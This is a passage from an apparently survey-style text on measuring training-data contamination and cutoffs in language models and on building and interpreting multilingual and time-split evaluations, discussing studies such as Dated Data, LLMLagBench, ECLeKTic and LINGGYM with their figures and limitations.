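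The search found 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and none of those released from 2023 on. The latest document it found was the statement of 2 November 2022, about a year before the cutoff given in OLMo-2's documentation. The corpus contained passages from 183 of the 189 statements released up to 2022, but from only 69 of the 183 sets of minutes. A match may come from a newspaper that quoted the statement, and a document without a match may be in the corpus in another form. Such misses are a bigger problem for old newspapers, because the corpus may contain the output of a different OCR program, and a single wrong letter prevents an exact match.

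### Estimating the effective cutoff

Where no one can search the corpus, the model's own behaviour gives some indication of when its training text ends. The original method uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens))

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's average perplexity on the versions from each month. A model that gave every token in a text a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. They took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

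For three models trained on the Pile, the method gave March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from 2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were earlier versions. New web crawls pick up many old copies of articles from other sites, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. FalconRW showed an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020, although its makers had excluded Wikipedia's own website from the training data.

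The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) use only the model's answers. They compiled 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week, and checked by hand that nobody could easily have answered them before the event. Another language model grades each answer from 0 to 2. An algorithm then looks for dates when the average grade shifts abruptly, counting a shift as a break only if this improves the fit enough to outweigh a penalty.

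The results often differ from what developers state, and even more from what the models answer when someone asks them for their cutoff:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Detected breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
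| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that multiple breaks reflect separate stages of training. But in their results, 13 of the 35 models, from nine companies, have a break between 12 and 26 February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same fortnight. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in web data that the companies share, seems a more natural explanation.

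Refusals also make it harder to tell what a model has read. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about events after its last break, but a developer can train a model to decline questions about events it has read about. Weak models may show no break, and the algorithm found none for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B because it scored so low throughout.

A model's effective cutoff is the date after which its knowledge becomes sparse, but its training data may include later texts. RedPajama behaved like a model from 2019, although its training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Test texts that the model cannot have seen should therefore come from after the latest plausible date of its training data. The release date is a safe limit for a model with downloadable weights, but it is less safe for a model behind a company's interface, because the company may update the model.

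### Testing for memory of items and answers

Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or their translations in a model's training data. Membership inference tries to detect it by using the model's behaviour to judge whether a given text was in that data. One popular score, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text, usually the bottom 20%. A model should assign very low probabilities to few tokens in a text it was trained on, so a high average suggests exposure.

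Researchers usually measure how well such a score works by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Membership scores can mislead when the seen and unseen texts come from different periods. Arunkumar and colleagues tested them on 429 committee documents from 2000 to 2026, using ChronoGPT, a family of small models each trained only on text from before a fixed date. For the model with a 2011 cutoff, they compared the average log-probability of documents released before and after that date. The AUC was 0.16, meaning that in 84% of pairs, the document the model could not have seen scored higher than the one it might have seen. They attribute this to changes in the committee's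 language over the decades.

On OLMo-2, whose corpus was available to check against, the scores sorted documents by era and type, with no detectable sign of exposure beyond that. For the smaller of two versions, Min-K% separated the documents found in the corpus from the others with an AUC of 0.77. But it separated statements from minutes even better, at 0.83, and the corpus contained nearly all the statements and a minority of the minutes. Among documents of the same type from the same year, the AUC for separating those found in the corpus from the others fell to 0.54, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

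The same problem affects any audit of historical or foreign-language test data. A newspaper from 1850 will score as less familiar to a model than one from 1990, whether or not either was in its training data. It would be fairer to compare the test pages with pages from the same newspaper and decade that were not online before the model's release.

A model can also remember an answer without having seen the test item. Arunkumar and colleagues tested this by asking models whether US economic growth in a given quarter between 2000 and 2024 had been above or below 2%, according to the first official estimate. The prompt contained no economic information. A model that could not know the outcome would be expected to have an AUC of 0.5, and some came close. When the researchers put each question to the ChronoGPT model whose training had ended before the quarter's result came out, the combined AUC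 was 0.48.

However, the single ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff reached 0.64. Arunkumar and colleagues give this figure for models that cannot have seen the outcome, but it covers all 100 quarters, including 47 whose outcomes could have been in the model's training data. On the other 53, the model scored 0.59. The models with 2015 and 2019 cutoffs scored higher on the quarters whose outcomes they could not have seen, at 0.66 and 0.70, but these figures rest on only 37 and 21 quarters. A model can still reach such scores without having seen the outcomes, because strong and weak growth cluster in certain years, and a model's tendency to associate particular dates with one answer can happen to match those clusters.

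Seven ordinary open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of them did significantly better than the combined ChronoGPT models whose training text ended before the outcomes, after correction for multiple comparisons. This is good evidence that they have memorised which years had strong growth. It is unclear whether they have memorised individual quarters, because few years contain both strong and weak ones. None of the seven did significantly better after correction than the ChronoGPT model with a 2024 cutoff, whose training text also extended past the outcomes, so the study doesn't establish that the larger models have memorised more than this small one.

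A similar question, whether the committee raised or lowered interest rates on a given date, shows why models that can't know the answer are needed for comparison. One ordinary model reached an AUC of 0.95, which looks like near-perfect memory. But DatedGPT models, a second family with fixed cutoffs, scored 0.79 on rate changes that happened after their training ended. Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain that score and drew no conclusion from this question.

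The study also tested whether models' memory of the outcomes improved forecasts. It fed each model's reading of the committee's documents into a statistical model that estimated current growth from the data available at the time, for 50 quarters between 2012 and 2024. Compared with readings from models that could not have known the outcomes, readings from models that could have known them changed the forecast error by between a 0.9% increase and a 3.4% reduction. But the test could reliably detect only improvements of at least 8.8% to 13.1%, so the result doesn't rule out a real advantage of a few percent. The study covers one central bank and two kinds of outcome, and its models with known training cutoffs are all small.

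### Leakage through translation

Searches for matching text fail when the training data contain a test in another language. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, produced this situation on purpose. They translated three English multiple-choice tests into seven languages and continued the training of two models on the translations, one language at a time. Then they gave the models the original English tests. For Llama 3 8B, the percentages of right answers were:

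| Test | Before | After training on the English items | After training on translations (lowest to highest of seven languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 to 80.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (reasoning) | 60.8 | 91.6 | 46.2 to 79.9 |
| MathQA (mathematics) | 42.0 | 97.8 | 81.7 to 95.1 |

French, Italian and Spanish translations raised the MMLU score by 15 to 17 points, while German raised it by only 1.4. Some translations of ARC-Challenge lowered the score, perhaps because the translations, which Llama itself had produced, were poor.

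Three existing detectors missed almost all of the contamination from translated test items. One checks whether a model assigns higher probability to the test items in their original order, as it might if it had memorised the file. It flagged one of the 42 models trained on translations, when about two would be expected by chance. Another measures how accurately a model reproduces the answer options when given the question. For Llama on MMLU, this accuracy rose from 10% to 73% after training on the English items, but fell below 5% after training on translations. The third, which has the model fill in a missing answer option, could not reliably identify even the models trained on the English items.

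Yao and colleagues therefore devised a test that doesn't depend on wording. They replaced the wrong options for each question with correct answers to other questions. This makes the test easier for a model that understands the questions, since many of the new options are obviously irrelevant. But a model that has only memorised which answers are correct will have memorised several of the options. On the altered MMLU, the original Llama's score rose from 63.8% to 90.1%, while the score of the version trained on Spanish translations fell from 80.6% to 62.8%.

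The method works less well on models with an unknown history. Yao and colleagues suspect the small model Phi-2 of contamination because its MMLU score rose only from 23.8% to 25.0% with easier options. But guessing among four options gives 25%, and a model that can't do the task at all won't gain from easier options either, so Phi-2's result is no evidence of memorisation. The experiments also used unusually heavy exposure, with 36 passes over the translated items.

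Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) varied the amount of exposure in a follow-up with Arabic, *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*. They fine-tuned four small models on English training questions plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test items in Arabic. English MMLU accuracy rose at every step for all four models, with Mistral 7B going from 0.577 with no Arabic items to 0.690 with all of them. Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, never scored above chance on MMLU, and a test of whether models recall an answer's original position gave a strong signal only for the Llama model.

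The models trained on more Arabic items also had more training in total, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the gain may come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions. A control group trained on the same number of unrelated Arabic questions would have separated the two effects. On XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer, full exposure raised the score for three models and lowered Mistral's from 0.302 to 0.114.

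Abbas and colleagues propose a different warning sign, the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. For Qwen3-1.7B, this share rose from 9% to 80% when half the test items were in its training data, then fell to 49% when all of them were. Mistral's share rose only from 24% to 31%, although it had the largest gain in accuracy. The measure is particularly hard to interpret in research on transfer, because a model with real cross-lingual knowledge would also give the same answer in every language.

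In both experiments, the model saw translated items and then took an English test. In transfer studies, the model has more often seen a well-known English test and then takes it in another language, such as Swahili or Thai. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, describe this form of contamination as poorly understood. It could affect much of the field, since 56% of the dataset-language pairs in the 51 multilingual benchmarks they surveyed are translations.

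They also ran two detectors on seven recent open models. STAMP compares a model's results on the original items with its results on nine paraphrases of each, and flags a model-language pair if the difference is statistically significant. In DCQ, a quiz-based test, the model must pick the original item from among altered versions, and guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Benchmark | Released | Flagged by STAMP | Recognised in DCQ |
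|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | 2019 | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2022 | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM (mathematics, African languages) | 2024 | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge) | 2024 | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| MILU (knowledge, Indian languages) | 2024 | 0.0% | 21.7% |

STAMP would flag about 5% of combinations by chance, so the figures for INCLUDE and MILU give no sign of contamination. The older benchmarks have clearly leaked, by both measures. The methods give different results on Flores, a translation benchmark. Earlier studies had flagged all seven of the models they checked, while STAMP flagged only 1.2% of combinations in a newer set. Uppadhyay and colleagues say the results differ because the earlier methods test for familiar wording, while STAMP tests for better performance on that wording.

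The detectors may also be weaker in the languages where contamination matters most. Both need another language model to rewrite the test items, and that model writes worse in languages with little training text. Uppadhyay and colleagues ran DCQ on 85 datasets, one for each combination of benchmark and language. In eight of them, the altered items were so close to the originals that the quiz was nearly unsolvable. A low recognition rate in Amharic could therefore mean either that the model has not seen the items or that the quiz is bad. The benchmark name used in the prompt can also change the result. On the same 100 English questions, Gemma 3 12B's recognition rate differed by 23 percentage points depending on whether the prompt called them MGSM or AfriMGSM.

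### When the corpus is closed

Developers rarely document what their models have already seen. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked the documentation of 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. Developers reported contamination tests for only three of them, and none of those tests covered leakage between languages. None of the documentation for the eight closed models listed the languages in the training data.

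For recent material, an outsider can still filter by date. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting world events, excludes a question for any model whose recorded cutoff falls after the question opened. The filter has to be applied to each model separately because their cutoffs differ. Without it, models with recent cutoffs looked better at forecasting than they were, because many of the events were already under way when their training text ended.

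Date filters don't help with a newspaper from 1820, because it is older than any modern model's cutoff. Researchers can instead choose pages that an archive has never published, or use a vintage model (one trained only on text from before a chosen date), if no later text has leaked into its corpus. Tests on little-documented languages can reveal how much a score depends on exposure. Researchers can also check publishers' catalogues, Wikipedia and Common Crawl's language statistics to see whether a language or work was widely available online. If it was, it is safer to assume that the model has seen it.

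If such checks find nothing, the paper should state which ones the researchers ran and describe exposure as unknown. It should call test material "unseen" only if the training data or the dates rule out exposure. For a closed model tested on published Finnish newspapers, it would be more accurate to say that the prompt contained no worked examples, that the model had certainly been exposed to Finnish, and that its exposure to these pages is unknown.

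## Building test data in other languages

A researcher who wants to test a model in Kannada or Swahili can translate an existing English test, ask native speakers to write a new one, or give the model the same items in several languages. For languages with almost no text online, researchers can also build tests from linguists' grammars or invent a language. Each option answers a different question:

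| Test data | What a score can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of an existing test | Whether the model can do a known task in another language | Translation errors, foreign subject matter, leakage from the original |
| Items by native speakers | Whether the model copes with what speakers actually say | Difficulty may differ between languages |
| Parallel items, with only the language changed | How much the change of language costs | One language usually supplies the originals |
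| Languages with little or no online text | What the model can do with little or no exposure | Few people can write or check the items |

### What translation does to a test

Most multilingual tests are translations from English. Uppadhyay and colleagues classified only 36% of dataset-language pairs as native and 8% as partly adapted. Translation saves work because the same items can be used in every language. But a translated item can have the wrong meaning, and even an accurate one can make no sense to speakers of the language.

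Kabra, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding*, measured how often translated test items are wrong or culturally irrelevant. They translated Fig-QA, an English test of figurative language, with Google Translate and checked 100 items in each of three languages. The translation was wrong for 13% of the French items, 21% of the Japanese and 40% of the Hindi, often because an English figure of speech, such as a "sharp" conversation, has no direct equivalent. Separately, they judged 17% of the French and Japanese items and 20% of the Hindi items culturally irrelevant. For example, one American writer wrote "as classic as pancakes for breakfast" to mean very classic. Most people in Japan don't consider pancakes a traditional breakfast, so the opposite answer would suit them better.

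With only 100 items per language, the true error rate for Hindi could be anywhere from about 31% to 50%, and the cultural figures for the three languages are statistically indistinguishable. Translation software has improved since 2023, so the error rates are probably lower today. The cultural figures would stay much the same even with perfect translation, because it would preserve culturally specific details such as the pancakes.

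Some tests can't be translated. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* gives an example of why tests of word senses need sentences from each language. The English word *mole* can mean an animal or a mark on the skin, while the Hindi word for the skin mark, *til*, also means a sesame seed. A question about whether two sentences use *mole* in the same sense may therefore have no Hindi counterpart.

Native items avoid these problems, but they cost more and cover less. According to Uppadhyay and colleagues, the tests most grounded in local culture tend to cover the fewest languages. Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of native test data, because researchers there built several datasets from scratch, while tests of European and East Asian languages rely most on translation. The ten best-resourced languages in the survey have tests in a median of 14 task categories, while the 160 least-resourced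 typically have tests in one to three. For many languages, claims of general competence therefore rest on little more than tests of translation and text classification.

### Separating language from concepts

Native tests are also hard to compare with each other. If a model scores lower on Kannada metaphors written by Kannada speakers than on English metaphors written by Americans, it may have trouble with the Kannada language or with the things Kannada speakers compare, or the Kannada items may be harder.

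Kabra and colleagues tried to break this gap into parts. They asked native speakers of seven languages to write pairs of figurative expressions that begin alike but differ in meaning, along with a literal interpretation of each. The model sees one expression and picks one of two interpretations, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Apart from pronouns, only six things appeared in comparisons in every language: sky, ant, ocean, fire, sun and day.

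They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model from 2019, on English examples and tested it in the other languages. The model had no labelled examples in the target languages, but its pretraining data included text in six of the seven. Then they translated the target items into English by machine and tested the model again. The two gaps are:

- language gap = score on the English translation − score on the original item
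- concept gap = score on the native English test − score on the English translation

The larger version of XLM-R scored 81.5% on the native English test, which gives these results for three of the languages:

| Language | Original | Translated into English | Language gap | Concept gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannada | 58.1 | 63.7 | 5.6 | 17.8 |
| Swahili | 58.2 | 75.3 | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Indonesian | 78.1 | 77.5 | −0.6 | 4.0 |

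Kannada and Swahili have almost the same score, apparently for different reasons. Translation into English recovers most of the loss in Swahili but less than a quarter of it in Kannada. This fits the finding that the Swahili items share more objects of comparison with English than items in any other language do, partly because of references to Christianity. Translation doesn't help in Indonesian, which has about 45 times as much pretraining text as Kannada.

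These scores are out of date, because far stronger models have replaced XLM-R, but the method is still useful if one reads the gaps with care. Kabra and colleagues describe both gaps as upper bounds because of translation errors. That is right for the concept gap but not for the language gap, because a bad translation lowers the middle score and so makes the language gap look too small. In the extreme case of Yoruba, GPT-3 scored 50.3% on the originals and 48.8% on the translations, both at chance level. The calculated concept gap is 26.1 points, but a translation that had lost the meaning of the items would give the same result.

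Across all languages, XLM-R answered 19.1% of the items correctly only after translation and 15.5% only before it. Kabra and colleagues think careful translation would eliminate the errors that appeared only after translation. Some of these errors are probably due to chance, though, since a model that guesses between two options on both versions will often get one right and the other wrong.

The concept gap also includes the effect of any other difference between the tests. For example, the writers of the English items were given random words as prompts, while the writers in the other languages composed freely. Accuracy on items that annotators had marked as requiring cultural knowledge was only slightly lower than accuracy overall (61.7% compared with 64.0%). Kabra and colleagues suggest that annotators may have overlooked knowledge that seemed ordinary to them, but this small difference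 gives little support to the view that unfamiliar culture explains most of the gap.

A fuller design would add a fourth score, for the English metaphors translated into Kannada, to check whether the effects of language and concepts interact. Human translators should handle both directions and mark the items that make no sense to speakers of the other language.

### Asking for facts that one language covers

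Metaphors test understanding. Transfer of factual knowledge needs a different design, because a model that knows the capital of France in twelve languages may simply have read it in all twelve. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLEKTIC*, tried to find facts that a model had probably read in only one language. Their test, ECLeKTic, covers English, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish. They built it as follows:

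1. From the July 2023 copy of each language's Wikipedia, they sampled 100 articles that had at least 100 views that year and no equivalent in the other eleven languages.
2. They gave the first ten sentences of each article to Gemini, which wrote a question and answer.
3. Human annotators discarded questions about general knowledge and added missing context. A Hebrew question about the television series "Survivor", for example, had to specify the Israeli version.
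4. They translated each question by machine into the other eleven languages, and a second group of annotators corrected the results.
5. They put all 384 questions to each model in all twelve languages, 4,608 questions in total, without the article. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the answers with the article's text in view.

One question asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters in German films. The answer, Tobias Meister, had an article only in the German Wikipedia, so German is the source language. The overall score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in both the source and the target language. The transfer score has the same numerator but counts only the questions that the model got right in the source language. Dividing the first by the second therefore gives the model's accuracy in the source languages, which the last column shows:

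| Model | Overall | Transfer | Source-language accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% | 22% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9% |

Gemini 2.0 Pro has the best overall score because it answered more questions correctly in their source language; its transfer score is no better than GPT-4o's. The transfer scores may also be slightly too high, because the 4,608 questions include each question in its source language, where transfer is perfect by definition. If the average covers all of them, a model that transferred nothing would still score 8.3%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores do not describe the current state of the art.

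A shared script seems to help transfer between languages. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, transfer was lowest from Portuguese to Japanese (23.5%) and highest from German to Indonesian (100%), although the test has only 16 German questions. Indonesian is unrelated to the European languages in the test but uses the same alphabet, and its results were much like theirs.

Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash progressively stronger hints. Telling it to use its knowledge from other languages raised the overall score only from 34.5% to 35.3%. Naming the source language raised it to 41.4%, and adding the article's title raised it to 47.4%. When the prompt contained the passage itself, in the source language, the score was 94.3%. The model could read across languages almost perfectly, so its main difficulty was retrieving facts it had learned in another language.

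This method relies on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the models' training data. English web pages may name Tobias Meister as Brad Pitt's German voice even though he has no English Wikipedia article. If a model learned the fact from such a page, ECLeKTic would wrongly count a correct English answer as transfer. Goldman and colleagues checked their results with a second set of 964 questions, drawn from popular articles that lacked an equivalent in at least one language. The results were similar, with Gemini 2.0 Pro scoring 67.8% on transfer. But the second set relies on the same assumption about missing articles, so it can't test that assumption.

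### Removing facts from the training data

Researchers who train the model themselves don't need a stand-in. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training an English model with 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English to preserve what it had already learned. They trained several versions, each on a different edition of the Persian text.

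The test consists of 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. A native speaker wrote Persian sentence templates, and the model's answer is whichever of five candidates makes the completed sentences most probable, so random guessing would score 20%. In the harder version, the wrong candidates resemble the right one. For example, the wrong candidates for an Iranian's birthplace are other large Iranian cities, so the model can't succeed just by recognising a Persian name.

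Oji and colleagues call a fact's result "transfer" if the model also answered correctly in English and "non-transfer" if it did not. The percentages of right answers in Persian on the harder version were:

| Persian training text | All facts | Right in English (transfer) | Wrong in English (non-transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Complete | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| No sentence with both the subject and the answer | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
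| No sentence with the subject | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Similar amount of text removed, all subjects and answers kept | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |

The model with the complete Persian text resembles the models that ECLeKTic tests. Its transfer score is 59.7%, but this score alone does not show how much came from English. When Oji and colleagues removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects, the score fell to 39.9%. The baseline is the English model that had never been trained on Persian, which scored 26.0% on all facts and 27.5% on those it got right in English. So about 20 of the 32 points above the 27.5% baseline depended on Persian sentences about the subjects.

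Removing a similar amount of other text left the score unchanged (last row), so the model did not get worse merely because it had less text. Careful removal matters because, even without sentences that contained both "Einstein" and "Princeton", the model could apparently still connect the two across neighbouring sentences (third row).

With all mentions removed, the model did 15.5 points better on facts it had learned in English than on those it hadn't. The gap was only 3.4 points for the English-only model, so the facts learned in English were not simply much easier to guess. The 12.1-point difference between these gaps is the study's best evidence that some knowledge transferred from English to Persian. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 23 points if the results are treated as independent samples.

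The 39.9% also overstates how many facts transferred from English to Persian, because it includes lucky guesses. If the model guessed correctly on 27.5% of the facts that did not transfer, about 17% transferred, since 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.275 ≈ 0.40. Some of the English answers must also have been lucky guesses, so of the facts the model knew in English, the share it could also retrieve in Persian was probably somewhat higher than 17%.

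This kind of evidence is stronger than ECLeKTic's because the researchers decided which facts the Persian text would contain. In ECLeKTic, the facts that appear in one language differ from other facts in many ways, including how famous they are. Here the same 500 facts appear in every condition. In the notation of causal inference, do(X = 0) means that someone sets X to 0, as opposed to finding cases where it happens to be 0. Oji and colleagues want to estimate:

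E[Y | do(Xₑ = 1), do(Xₚ = 0), do(M = 0)] − E[Y | do(Xₑ = 0), do(Xₚ = 0), do(M = 0)]

Y is 1 for a correct answer in Persian and 0 otherwise. Xₑ and Xₚ indicate whether the fact is available from the English and the Persian text, respectively, and M represents shallow clues such as a Persian-sounding name. Removing sentences approximates do(Xₚ = 0), and using similar wrong candidates approximates do(M = 0). The study has no direct equivalent of do(Xₑ = 0), which would require retraining the English model without the facts. Oji and colleagues use the 20% chance level in the derivation, but the observed floor of 26.0% is a safer comparison.

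The intervention may also remove too much, because a model that has never seen Einstein's name in Persian script may know the fact but fail to recognise the person. To test this, Oji and colleagues replaced the sentences with neutral ones that kept the name, which lowered accuracy on all facts from 32.4% to 28.0%. When they phrased the test as questions, the same change raised accuracy by 2.9 points, so it is unclear how much the missing names matter.

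Facts about globally known subjects transferred more often (41.5%) than facts about Persian subjects (25.0%), which are far rarer in the English text. But the Persian figure is based on only about 24 facts that the model got right in English. The study also covers just one small model and one pair of languages with different scripts, and the ECLeKTic results suggest that facts might transfer more often between languages that share a script.

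### Supplying the passage

Other tests put the necessary information in the prompt and change only the language of that information. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) did this with 150 articles from the online library of Jehovah's Witnesses, whose human translators work in many languages that other publishers neglect. Each model read an article in one of 18 languages and answered English questions about it in English. The score, Token-F1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer.

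On the questions that required inference or an understanding of the whole text, the average score was 0.456 with the English article and 0.078 lower across 16 target languages (95% interval 0.072 to 0.084). The results for the five models, the newest in any of these studies, were:

| Model | Loss from English to the target languages | Loss from Portuguese to the target languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.062 | 0.012 |
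| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.063 | 0.009 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.078 | 0.019 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.084 | 0.022 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.101 | 0.022 |

A model whose score drops sharply from English to the target languages isn't necessarily bad in those languages. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score, 0.489, and its score in the target languages, about 0.39, was still slightly above the five-model average.

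Most of the loss already appears in Portuguese, a language with plenty of training data. The scoring is one likely reason. A model that reads the English article can copy its wording, which the English reference answer probably shares, while a model that reads Portuguese has to translate and may choose a synonym. The losses were largest on questions that asked for a literal detail, where copying helps most. The second column of the table is therefore a better measure of the disadvantage of small languages, and it shows an average loss of only 0.016.

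Scores differed widely between languages. Swahili scored 0.016 higher than Portuguese, while Ayacucho Quechua scored 0.059 lower, Aymara 0.048 lower and Fon, a language of Benin, 0.043 lower. Human judges compared pairs of English answers without knowing the language of the article. They preferred the answer from the better-resourced language in 61.6% of 138 decisive comparisons, so the effect isn't purely an artefact of word matching.

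A model may also answer correctly without understanding the passage, from general knowledge or from clues in the question. da Silva and Eicher therefore asked some of the questions without any article. For model m, item i and language l, they define the context gain as:

G(m, i, l) = score with the article in language l − score without an article

Without an article, the average score was 0.285. Including the article raised the score by 0.147 in English, 0.090 in Swahili, 0.087 in Portuguese, 0.026 in Aymara, 0.016 in Ayacucho Quechua and 0.006 in Fon.

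The questions are always in English, so the score without an article is the same for every language. Subtracting it does not change the difference between two languages' scores, but it provides a baseline for measuring how much the models benefit from reading the article. In this sample, the models scored about 0.432 with the English article, 0.291 with the Fon one and 0.285 with none. The Fon article therefore gave only about 4% of the benefit of the English one, even though the Fon score was two thirds of the English score.

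These figures come from only 36 questions and four models, without confidence intervals, and the prompts and sampling settings differed between the two conditions. The contrast between English and Fon is large enough to take seriously, but the order of languages with similar gains is unreliable. A larger control of this kind would need few extra runs, since one run of each question without the passage serves all the languages.

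### Languages with little or no text online

For the smallest languages, the best available material often comes from linguists. A reference grammar describes a language systematically and illustrates each rule with glossed examples. Each example shows a sentence divided into meaningful parts, with a label for each part and an English translation. *LINGGYM* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses 19,612 such examples from 18 published grammars. Most of the languages are from Africa and the Pacific, such as Ulwa in Papua New Guinea. One word is removed from each sentence, and models choose it from four options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

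The prompts contained increasing amounts of help:

| Information in the prompt | Lowest of ten models | Highest of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| + labels for the parts | 30.8% | 48.2% |
| + explanation from the grammar | 39.4% | 65.5% |
| + English translation | 50.3% | 81.2% |

All ten models did better than chance even with the bare sentence. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have seen some of the languages, since the grammars are freely available online. That is plausible, but the models could instead have drawn on related languages. A third of the examples are in Pichi, an English-based creole, or Papuan Malay, a variety of a language with many millions of speakers. One Pichi sentence begins "Di gɛ́l pikin", meaning "this girl child", and a model could make some sense of it without having seen any Pichi. Patterns within a sentence,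 such as agreement between words, might also help a model eliminate wrong options.

The bare-sentence score is therefore a better baseline than 25% for measuring how well a model uses a grammar. DeepSeek-R1 32B, the best model with full information, rose from 39.6% to 48.2% with the labels, 65.5% with the explanation and 81.2% with the translation. The last increase is the hardest to interpret because the researchers could not reliably remove the missing word's meaning from the translation. The increase from the explanation is better evidence that the model can apply a written rule to an unfamiliar language. That skill is useful to linguists, but it is different from already knowing the language. Yang and colleagues did not test the largest models of 2025, so the scores don't show what the best models can do now.

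An invented language almost completely removes the problem of exposure, if its description is also new. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of fictional languages to several models, including GPT-4o, Qwen, OLMo and Llama, without giving any examples of the output. They designed the rules to make correct answers go against common patterns in ordinary text, so a model that only reproduced familiar word sequences should fail.

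Zimmerman and colleagues collected 50 outputs per model and rule, and varied the wording of most prompts. In all three groups of tasks, the outputs shifted as the rules required. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and some translations matched the answer key exactly, although the models differed a good deal. The researchers fairly call the result an existence proof, since it shows that some models can follow new linguistic rules without examples. But the instructions were in natural language, and a few designed rules are much simpler than Fon or Aymara, which have irregular forms and words whose meaning depends on local life. Success on such a test therefore can't establish that a model will cope with a real language it has never seen.

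Most languages have no broad test. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, count fewer than 30 languages with comprehensive benchmarks that are not machine translations. They propose measuring how well a model translates into a language as a first check that needs few resources, because collections of human translations cover about 200 languages. For the model Phi-4, they correlated translation quality with scores on nine other tests across languages. The median correlation was between 0.87 and 0.91, depending on which of three automatic measures of translation quality they used.

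Part of this agreement may come from the tests themselves. Belebele, a reading test with a correlation of 0.94 across 115 languages, takes its passages from FLORES-200, one of the translation collections in the study. The version of the commonsense test HellaSwag used here, which has a correlation of 0.97, was machine-translated from English. The translations are probably worst in the languages that are hardest to translate into, which would lower Phi-4's scores there even if the model understood the language well.

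On INCLUDE, which tests regional knowledge in 44 languages, the median correlation was only 0.62. Translation quality can therefore help a researcher decide which languages to examine first, but a high translation score is weak evidence that the model knows what local people know. Testing for that knowledge still requires questions from speakers of the language.

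## Testing on text written after the training data

In a time-ordered split, machine learning researchers train a model on text from before a chosen date and test it on text from after that date. They more often use a random split, in which they shuffle all the documents and set some aside for testing. If the documents date from 2010 to 2019, each year then makes up about the same share of the test data as of the training data. A politician who first made the news in 2018 will appear in both, so the test includes a name the model was trained on. The score shows how well the model handles more text from the same years, but not how well it will handle text from 2020.

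### What a random split hides

Earlier researchers had used time-ordered splits for tasks such as translation and name recognition. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) applied them to language modelling. For each of three English collections, they trained two models with 287 million parameters on equal amounts of text. The "time-stratified" model's training text ended in September 2017, while the control model's training text ran to the end of 2019 but excluded the test documents. Both models were tested on the same 1,000 documents from each month of 2018 and 2019.

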